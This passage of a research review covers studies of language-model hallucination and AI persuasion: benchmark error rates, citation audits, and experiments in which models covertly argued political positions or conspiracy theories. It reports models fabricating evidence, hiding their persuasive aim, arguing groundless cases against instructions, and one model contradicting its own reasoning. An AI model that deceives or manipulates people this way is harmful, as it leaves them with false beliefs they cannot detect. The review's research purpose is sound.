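Stronger models did better. The average error rate without search fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini, 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2. Letting a model reason before it answered usually helped too, although DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Adding more reasoning did not steadily lower the error rate. In the legal conversations, Opus 4.5 had nearly the same error rate at low, medium and high effort (46%, 45% and 45%), while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073.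 A model that reasons for longer tends to write a more detailed answer, which contains more claims that could be wrong.

Fan and colleagues published these results in February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger models. If the trend within each model family has continued, the newer models' error rates on HalluHard are lower, but these results don't show by how much.

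### What retrieval fixes

With web search, language models can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with reasoning and search was 95% accurate, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong. Results for longer answers on HalluHard are more mixed, because the judge recorded separately whether a source existed and whether it supported the claim.

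In the research conversations, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Claims that their source did not support fell from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. So a model with search usually cites a real source but still often misreports it. One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models could not open these from the links they found, so they had to describe papers they had not read in full.

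Search did not help everywhere. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions was slightly higher with search than without, as was Opus 4.5's on programming.

Commercial legal research tools retrieve text from curated legal databases, which should work better than searching the open web. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested several of these tools and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The tools tested are now old, so these figures are best read as historical.

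HalluHard partly updates that study, because Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from it. General-purpose models with web search failed on 33% and 36% of claims, whereas the earlier rates of 17% to 33% were for whole answers. If an answer contains five claims, each with an independent 33% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 86%. HalluHard is therefore a far harsher test, and the two sets of figures cannot show whether legal tools have improved.

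Newer legal benchmarks have begun to disqualify documents for false content. In the current version of a test built with the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each finished document against the source files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Lists of references

In a citation audit, researchers ask a model for references and look them up. One of the largest audits, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, covers 69,557 references from ten models, most of them small or inexpensive. The requests were about AI, biomedicine, climate science and structural engineering. Software searched three scholarly databases for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 100. The title counted for 60% of the score, and the authors and year for 20% each. References that scored at least 80 were counted as real.

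By this rule, 42% of the references were hallucinated, from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But more than half of these failures scored between 65 and 79, and when a model with web search looked up 75 references in that band, it found that 71 were genuine. Counting the whole band as real lowers the overall rate to 17% and the range across models to 9–24%. Only 6% of the original failures, or 2.5% of all the references, resembled no indexed publication.

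The same references are 42%, 17% or 2.5% false, depending on the rule. The highest figure counts many real works with garbled details as false. The lowest leaves out invented titles that resemble real ones, as many do. The middle figure is probably the closest to the share of references that a reader could not trace to a real work. It is also the fairest to compare with Walters and Wilder's older figures, 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, which came from manual checks.

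Haiku 4.5 did well on AA-Omniscience and badly here because the tasks reward different behaviour. It often declined to answer hard questions, which helps a model's score on AA-Omniscience, but when asked for references it supplied 6,834, almost twice as many as GPT-5-mini. Its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, had a lower failure rate (49%), so newer models are not always better. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini.

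Failure rates varied by subject, from 27% in AI research to 50% in structural engineering, which has fewer open publications. All ten models also did worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, by 19 points overall. Results also varied by subject in an earlier mental health study that the audit describes, in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

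Real references also recur across attempts more often than invented ones. Of the titles that only one model supplied, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87% of those that two models supplied and 96% of those that three or more supplied. Asking several models is therefore an easy first filter, although it checks only whether a work exists.

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, isolated the effect of familiarity by testing three freely accessible models on two similar privacy laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is well known, while Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law is newer and much less discussed online. The models had to name the article of the law that governs a given matter, and could reply that they were unsure or that no such article exists.

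On these direct questions, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time about the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time about the Saudi law. They fabricated an article number in 60% to 77% of their answers about the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic or in English made no consistent difference. The models' stated confidence did not help identify fabrications, since they gave 91% of them a confidence of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

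Alrajeh uses "fabrication" more broadly than most audits, to include naming an article that exists but covers something else. Many of the wrong answers were only an article or two away from the right one. The sample is also small, because usage limits on the free services cut the planned 720 responses to 372. Only 55 of those came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its 40% is probably based on about ten answers. Still, the gap between the two laws is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is very wide and consistent across the three models.

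Some questions had no correct article. For example, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach appears in the regulations that implement the Saudi law, not in the law itself. Models correctly declined 89% of these questions about the GDPR but only half of those about the Saudi law.

### Arguments built from supplied facts

Few tests examine arguments themselves. One that does, *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, had eight models argue made-up trade-secret disputes in May 2025. Each model received a current case and two precedents, all described as lists of standard legal "factors", such as "agreed not to disclose" or "security measures". It had to argue for the plaintiff from one precedent, reply for the defendant with the other, and then rebut the reply. GPT-4.1 extracted the factors that the argument attributed to each case, and Zhang and colleagues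 compared them with the lists.

When given the facts, the models invented little. The number of false factors was 0.4% to 10% of the number of real factors in the material, and GPT-4o did best. A typical error was to assign a factor from the current case to one of the precedents.

Dividing the number of false factors by the number supplied, rather than the number the model used, makes models that say little look more accurate. GPT-4o-mini mentioned only 42% of the real factors in the basic test. Its false factors equaled 3% of the number supplied, but made up about 7% of the factors in its arguments.

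Another test used cases with no factors in common, so neither precedent could support an argument. The models had instructions to say so and stop. GPT-4o did this in 26 of 30 cases, but three of the eight models argued every time, and a fourth stopped only once. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, then claimed that they shared two factors.

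Most of the factors in these groundless arguments were real, so a check for invented facts would pass much of the text. The models are old and newer ones may follow the instruction better, but the result shows that an argument can contain few false claims and still be unsound.

### How errors add up

A reader of an argument needs to know how many of its claims are false, which depends on its length as well as on the error rate. If each claim has the same chance *p* of being false, an argument with *n* claims contains *np* false ones on average. If the errors are also independent, the chance that it contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the conversation with 37 fact-checkable claims used as an example earlier, this gives:

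| Chance that a claim is false | Average number of false claims | Chance that all 37 are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 69% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 15% |
| 30% | 11.1 | Less than 1 in 500,000 |

So a model that is right 95% of the time would complete such a conversation without a false claim only about one time in seven.

The last column is accurate only if errors are independent, while the averages hold either way. In practice, errors cluster. One reason is that a model builds on what it has already written. Fan and colleagues found that error rates rose as conversations requiring citations went on, and that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. (In programming conversations, errors became rarer, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.) A second reason is that errors concentrate in subjects on which the model has poor information.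 Of the 90 fabrications that Alrajeh recorded, 82 concerned the Saudi law.

As an extreme case, suppose that one argument in ten is about a subject the model barely knows and half of that argument's claims are false, while the other nine arguments contain no errors. The overall error rate is still 5%, with an average of 1.9 false claims per argument. But 90% of the arguments contain no false claims, and the rest contain 18 or 19 each.

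Real arguments probably fall between the two cases, so the chance of an error-free conversation at a 5% error rate is likely above 15%. Because errors tend to cluster, a false claim in an argument is a reason to distrust the claims around it, particularly those on the same subject or from the same source.

### Why the rates do not carry over to persuasion

In almost all of these tests, the user asks for a fact, an explanation or a reading list and has no stake in the answer. Zhang and colleagues asked for arguments, but they supplied all the facts and had each model argue both sides.

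A request for a one-sided argument could lower the error rate because the model can choose its evidence and keep to well-known facts. Its error rate on those facts may be closer to LongFact's 1% than to HalluHard's 30%. Test designers, by contrast, look for questions that models get wrong. Artificial Analysis dropped questions once they became too easy, and half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations.

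Asking a model for an argument could also raise the rate of false statements. Precise, striking figures make an argument more convincing, but they are often thinly documented details that models get wrong. Some conclusions have little true evidence to support them, and the groundless trade-secret arguments suggest that many models, at least older ones, will argue for them anyway. Alrajeh also included questions that suggested a wrong answer, such as whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs the reporting of data breaches, when it covers data portability. The models agreed with the false suggestion in 19% of 52 answers. A request to argue for a false conclusion is a stronger suggestion than those questions were.

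The failure rates in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* apply only to people who ask for sources. The study also included 3,030 responses to prompts on the same topics that did not ask for references, and none of them contained a formal citation. Someone who asks a chatbot to make a case may get few references to look up and many unsourced figures, which citation audits don't count.

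## Experiments that count and check a persuader's claims

Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute led two large sets of experiments on how language models try to change people's minds. Both measured how far opinions moved, how accurate the models' claims were, and information density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the first set of experiments. In three experiments, UK adults held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political positions. There were 42,357 different participants. The headline figure of 76,977 counts people again if they joined more than one experiment.

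Participants first rated their agreement with a policy on three scales from 0 to 100. One policy was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then exchanged between two and ten messages with a model, which took nine minutes on average, and rated the policy again. The model had instructions to win support for the policy without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about harmless topics such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than the control group's, not that 10% of people changed sides.

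Each model also received instructions to follow one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The "information" strategy was to lead with evidence, look for facts the user probably didn't know, and cite specific studies and experts. Other strategies were to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, or listen at length before arguing. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible.

### How the claims were scored

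GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and any claim above 50 counted as accurate. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate.

To test the method, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to score 198 messages. The automated accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average of the professionals' scores, higher than the correlation of about 0.7 between the two professionals. For the number of claims in each message, the correlation between the automated counts and the professionals' counts was 0.87.

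That correlation is good support for comparing one group of conversations with another, but weaker support for the 81% itself, because a checker that scored every claim ten points too low would have the same correlation. All 198 messages also came from a single version of GPT-4o, and they were deliberately chosen to cover the whole range from false to true, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among typical messages. The software scored claims one at a time, so it could not detect paltering.

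### More facts, and less accurate ones

The information strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction to be persuasive. The next-best strategy improved on the plain instruction by a little over half as much, while appealing to moral values or listening first did worse than the plain instruction.

Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but its strength is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so other differences between conversations full of facts and those full of stories could explain part of the link. But they found the same pattern when they replaced the count of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. They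 estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

The cost was accuracy. The table shows the share of claims that the checker rated accurate for the two most persuasive models.

| Model | Other strategies | Information strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
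| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

With the information strategy, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. At the rates in the table, that is roughly nine or ten false claims instead of two. But the number of true claims also rose, from fewer than eight to more than fifteen.

Accuracy probably fell partly because a model can draw its first few claims from well-known facts but needs thinly documented details to reach 25. The instructions also encouraged the use of such details by asking for unfamiliar information and specific studies, and in Naboulsi's experiments a request for references was enough to increase fabrication. The scoring may also account for some of the fall, since automated checkers can reject obscure true claims, as SAFE did. The experiments don't show how much each factor contributed.

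### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to be more persuasive. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would turn out to be from what had been said so far. Its scores did not take into account whether a reply was true. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

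This procedure added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3 points for two of Meta's open Llama models. It also added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller Llama, which can run on modest hardware, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

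A second method trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but persuasiveness didn't measurably change.

Ordinary post-training by the developers had larger effects than either method. The third experiment compared four commercial models without the reward model:

| Model | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
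| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 11.8 points | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points | 81% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points | 69% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 8.6 points | 89% |

The later version of GPT-4o was about three points more persuasive than the earlier one, and more than twice as many of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these differences to post-training, because the two versions are probably the same size. OpenAI does not publish enough detail about its post-training to show which change was responsible.

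Among the three OpenAI models, the more persuasive ones were less accurate. Grok-3 didn't fit this pattern, as it was the least accurate of the four models but only the third most persuasive. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, 83% of claims by the much older GPT-3.5 were accurate, compared with 70% for GPT-4.5. It is best to compare these figures only within one experiment, because GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o each scored about ten points higher in the third experiment than in the second.

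Persuasion and accuracy can rise together. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes identical post-training, persuasion rose by 1.8 points and accuracy by about five points with each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model. The trade-off appeared when people pushed a model of a given size to make more claims or write more persuasive replies without also rewarding accuracy.

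### False claims per conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated how persuasive a language model could be under the most favourable conditions. They used a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of language model, strategy, training and personal information about the user, and examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among participants who had initially disagreed with the policy, the effect was about 26 points.

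Multiplying the number of claims by the share rated inaccurate gives the approximate number of false claims that a participant read:

| Conversations | Claims | Share inaccurate | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 16% | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Most persuasive | 22.5 | 30% | 6.8 | 15.8 |

The most persuasive conversations contained four times as many claims as the average conversation and more than seven times as many false claims. The error rate did not quite double, so a reader who looked only at that rate would miss most of the increase in false claims.

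The products are approximate because an error rate can be averaged over conversations or over claims. Across all claims, 19% were inaccurate, not 16%. Using 19% gives an average of about 1.1 false claims per conversation, which makes little difference to the comparison.

If every extra claim added 0.3 points, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points between the two rows. This check is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies, while the 500 conversations also differ in model and training.

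### Does falsehood do the persuading?

False claims and persuasion rose together, which is compatible with two explanations. The false claims may themselves persuade people, since a false statistic can be more striking than the real one. Or asking a model for more facts may increase both persuasion and mistakes, without the mistakes adding to the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation in two tests.

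In the first, they gave the larger Llama model the information strategy and, in some conversations, told it to use fabricated information. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. It did not increase persuasion, which was an estimated 0.7 points lower (95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher).

So telling this model to fabricate brought little or no advantage. But this is a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade, because the model was almost as accurate with the instruction to fabricate (about 73% of claims) as without it (75%). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that AIs are equally persuasive when telling the truth or lying. This arm of the experiment can't support so broad a statement, since both versions of the model mostly told the truth but also made many false claims.

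The second test used the average result from each randomised condition. It estimated how persuasion varied with the number of inaccurate claims while holding the total number of claims constant. Each additional inaccurate claim therefore meant one fewer accurate claim, so the estimate shows whether inaccurate claims were more or less persuasive than accurate ones.

False claims were never significantly more persuasive than true ones. In the third experiment, each additional true claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional false claim with 0.01 points more. In the second experiment, the figures were 0.49 and 0.14, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first part of the first experiment, false claims were far less persuasive than true ones, but that part included some tiny models that were inaccurate and probably bad at arguing in other ways too.

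This analysis compares conditions that differ in more than their errors, so it can't isolate the effect of a single false claim. Together with the fabrication arm, it makes it unlikely that these models were persuasive because of their false claims. Participants who believed what they read still ended up with several false beliefs, whether or not those beliefs changed their opinion of the policy.

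### AI against debaters and canvassers

The second set of experiments compared newer models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The human persuaders, who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising company. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the three experiments on opinions, all the models used the information strategy and argued about ten UK policies. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

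AI moved opinions by about 14 points, 6.0 more than the elite debaters did and 5.9 more than the canvassers did. The models wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words.

Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to the debaters' pace and message length to test whether this output explained the advantage. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The limited models were then as persuasive as debaters who had used a coaching tool to practise against the AI. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

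This is stronger evidence for the role of information than the comparison of strategies in the 2025 experiments, because the slowed models kept the information strategy. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, since these models were also told to write shorter messages, and people had to wait for their replies. A separate analysis that included the numbers of both claims and words linked persuasion more strongly to claims. The number of claims also helped predict which human persuaders did best, so the pattern isn't limited to machines.

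The extra claims seem to have diminishing returns. Removing 25 claims reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.3 in the earlier experiments, where conversations contained far fewer claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore relate persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling of the claims adds about the same amount.

The researchers don't know why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong argument, so that the content of most of them would hardly matter.

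### True claims and all claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. They compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, their number should have been the better predictor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

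This is hard to reconcile with the third of the 2025 experiments, in which false claims seemed to add almost nothing. Both results come from comparing group averages. A model that makes many false claims may also write well or choose its arguments cleverly, and with only 13 groups, one or two such models could explain much of the gap between 75% and 89%. A clean test would randomly assign people to true or false versions of the same claims within otherwise identical conversations. None of the existing results shows a clear advantage for false claims over true ones, but whether false claims persuade equally well or less well is still unknown.

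Participants mostly failed to notice the inaccuracy. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Errors in the ratings and in the automated scoring would both push the correlation towards zero, so listeners may be slightly better at noticing false claims than the correlation of 0.05 suggests. But there is little reason to expect them to do well, because the median conversation lasted 14 minutes and, by the estimate given earlier, an expert might need more than ten hours to check 37 claims. Listeners can judge whether a claim sounds plausible, but this helps little because false claims written by a language model usually sound plausible.

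Accuracy varied widely between the models, although they all used the same strategy of making many claims. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. This suggests that making many claims doesn't necessarily make a model inaccurate. Since audiences seem unable to filter out false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the models.

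### Accuracy on the left and the right

Models make more errors when they argue for some political positions than for others. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a conversation of about six minutes with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

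The results match Hackenburg's on the value of evidence. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, such as those in discussions of policy, persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personal qualities. But in all three countries, the models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

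*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, connects this difference to imbalances in what the models "know". The training text may contain fewer well-documented facts in favour of right-wing candidates, or more false claims about their opponents. The checking could also contribute if the checker's sources better fit one side's account of events. The finding does not show that right-wing policies are mistaken, because people can use false evidence to support a sound conclusion.

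Identical instructions can produce arguments of unequal accuracy. A voter who asked the same chatbot for the best case for each candidate could get noticeably more errors in one case than in the other, with no sign of which was less accurate.

### Is this persuasion or information?

All these results can be read favourably. The models persuaded people by giving them information, most of it true, rather than through flattery, emotional stories or psychological profiles of their users. In the 2025 experiments, adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A reasonable person should change their mind in response to relevant facts. Participants read about 16 true claims in the most persuasive conversations, compared with five in an average one. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed.

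One reply is that informing people requires more than true statements. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both 2025 studies, Argyle writes that the ideal of voters weighing up the evidence works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. In these experiments, researchers gave the models a conclusion to support. Science News reports that the election chatbots moved people towards the candidate they had liked less, so Trump and Harris voters moved in opposite directions. The full evidence can support at most one of those movements. Chatbots on either side could persuade people by paltering (misleading them with true statements), which an automated fact-check would miss.

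The error rates also weaken the favourable interpretation. In the average conversation in the 2025 experiments, participants read about five true claims for every false one. In the most persuasive conversations, they read just over two true claims for every false one. They learned more facts but also absorbed more errors, and the 2026 experiments suggest that they couldn't tell the facts from the errors. A rapid stream of claims may also make it harder to work out which ones matter.

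The experiments do not settle the question, partly because they measured how much participants felt they had learned rather than what they knew afterwards. False claims raised that feeling as much as true ones did, so it is a poor substitute for testing their knowledge.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a conversation with a model should be compared with whatever persuasion people would otherwise have met. Campaign leaflets, advertisements and canvassers are also selective, and often misleading. By that standard, one of the more accurate models could improve on a human persuader, while one of the less accurate models would probably make things worse. Neither would be as informative as a conversation that set out the best evidence on both sides.

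### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect in their experiments remained after more than a month.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the 2026 experiments for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. From the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people replied. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

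A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect, although repeated conversations might sustain or increase it. The follow-ups asked for people's opinions of policies but not whether they believed particular claims. Someone who has gone back to their old opinion of a policy may still believe a false statistic they read about it.

Persuasion that fades can still matter if people act on it at once. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which used concrete facts about what donations achieve, gave 21p more than the control group. Those who talked to a professional canvasser for the same charity gave about 7p more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

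### From paid experiments to ordinary conversations

All of Hackenburg's participants were paid volunteers from an online research platform, and many took part more than once. Adjusting the 2025 results to match the age, sex and education of the UK population made little difference. Willingness to have the conversation at all is harder to adjust for. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) notes that the effects outside an experiment may depend on whether people are willing to put effort into a long political discussion.

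Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven, so payment does not fully explain why they kept talking. But they had already agreed to take part in a study, and someone who comes across a political chatbot by chance may leave after the first message.

The experiments also used only text, which favors whoever can produce more of it. At a speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, one of the AI's 294-word messages would take about two minutes to say aloud. In a spoken debate, a model would have to make fewer claims or talk for much longer, and listeners could interrupt. When the models made 12 claims instead of 37, they were no more persuasive than coached debaters, so much of their advantage might disappear in speech.

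The accuracy figures will go out of date sooner than the findings about persuasion. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and newer models make fewer errors on several of the tests described earlier. But even at the 5% error rate in the earlier example, a 37-claim conversation would contain about two false claims, and listeners would probably be no better at spotting them.

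## Experiments that assign AI to argue for something false

Hackenburg's experiments can't show whether it is harder for a model to persuade people of something false, because they used issues such as whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero, which is partly a question of values and has true evidence on both sides. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models argue for conspiracy theories with some people and against them with others.

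In four experiments, 3,996 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people with ratings between 25 and 75, so that belief could rise or fall. Participants then exchanged messages with a model, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false. The experiments had no control group because earlier work with the same method had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a model about something else.

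### Belief rose as easily as it fell

The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of GPT-4o that had nearly all its safeguards removed through further training. The model was instructed to argue as a confident expert and was allowed to invent evidence. Average belief in the theory started at 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two changes could be due to chance.

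Participants also gave better ratings to the model that argued for the conspiracy. They scored it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the model that argued against. They found it more collaborative and its arguments stronger, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. They considered the two models equally unbiased. The higher ratings may be partly because participants had picked theories they found half-plausible, so a model that argued against one was also contradicting them.

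The averages were similar, but large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory and 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. Arguments in favour more often persuaded people only that the theory might be true.

The second experiment repeated the first with the standard GPT-4o and 814 new participants. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The model argued for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations when instructed to. Belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.9 points when the model was assigned to argue for it and fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against it. In an extreme case, a participant who was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour became 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

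### How accurate the claims were

As in Hackenburg's experiments, software extracted the models' claims and scored them from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The averages here cover only specific, checkable claims that supported the assigned side, and claims that scored below 40 counted as false. The table includes the third experiment, in which GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments.

| Experiment | Side argued | Change in belief | Average accuracy | False claims |
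|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | For | +13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| 1. Safeguards removed | Against | −12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | For | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | Against | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| 3. Told to be accurate | For | +4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| 3. Told to be accurate | Against | −11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the models had permission to invent evidence for either side, but they made far more false claims when they argued for the conspiracy theories, probably because someone arguing against a false theory has plenty of true evidence to use. Even so, about three-quarters of the claims in favour of the theories weren't false by this measure.

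The scores cover individual claims and leave out bad reasoning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) counted faulty reasoning and arithmetic as well as false claims, and found errors of these kinds in about half of its conversations with AI persuaders.

### An instruction to use only accurate arguments

The third experiment, with 818 participants, gave standard GPT-4o new instructions that required it to be both accurate and persuasive and no longer allowed it to invent evidence. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but arguments for them raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9.

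The smaller effect had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was told to argue for the theory, it didn't, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, GPT-4o did argue for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% as much as the standard model did. Combining the two groups gives 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points, close to the observed 4.6.

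If the model had argued for the theory every time, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points. Weaker arguments account for roughly 4.3 points of the drop from 11.9, and switching sides accounts for the other three. By this calculation, the weaker arguments mattered at least as much as switching sides, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to switching sides.

The division is rough, partly because the model's behavior determined which group each conversation fell into. The model probably kept arguing for the theories with the most true evidence and turned against those with the least. If so, accurate arguments for a typical false theory would be even weaker.

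The drop also comes from comparing two separately recruited samples, with average ages of 59 and 48, and the researchers didn't preregister the third experiment. A difference between the samples is unlikely to explain the drop, though, because arguments against the theories had a similar effect in both. The instruction also doesn't protect against people who want to mislead, since they can leave it out.

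### Paltering still worked

The accurate version of GPT-4o still increased belief in theories that were nearly all false, although only about one in seventeen of its supporting claims was false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In an invented example, a model arguing that governments spread chemtrails could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and that the CIA secretly drugged people in its MK Ultra programme. Both facts make the theory sound more likely, but neither is evidence that aircraft trails contain anything harmful.

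Accurate conversations could be persuasive even when the model was allowed to lie. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall average of 11.9. In the third experiment, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 5.1 points. These groups contained only about 95 conversations each, and the more accurate conversations may have been about theories with more true evidence for them. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a model needs many false claims to spread a false belief.

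### Newer models

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, used four of the most advanced models at the time. All had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the conspiracy.

| Model | Did argue for it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
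| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
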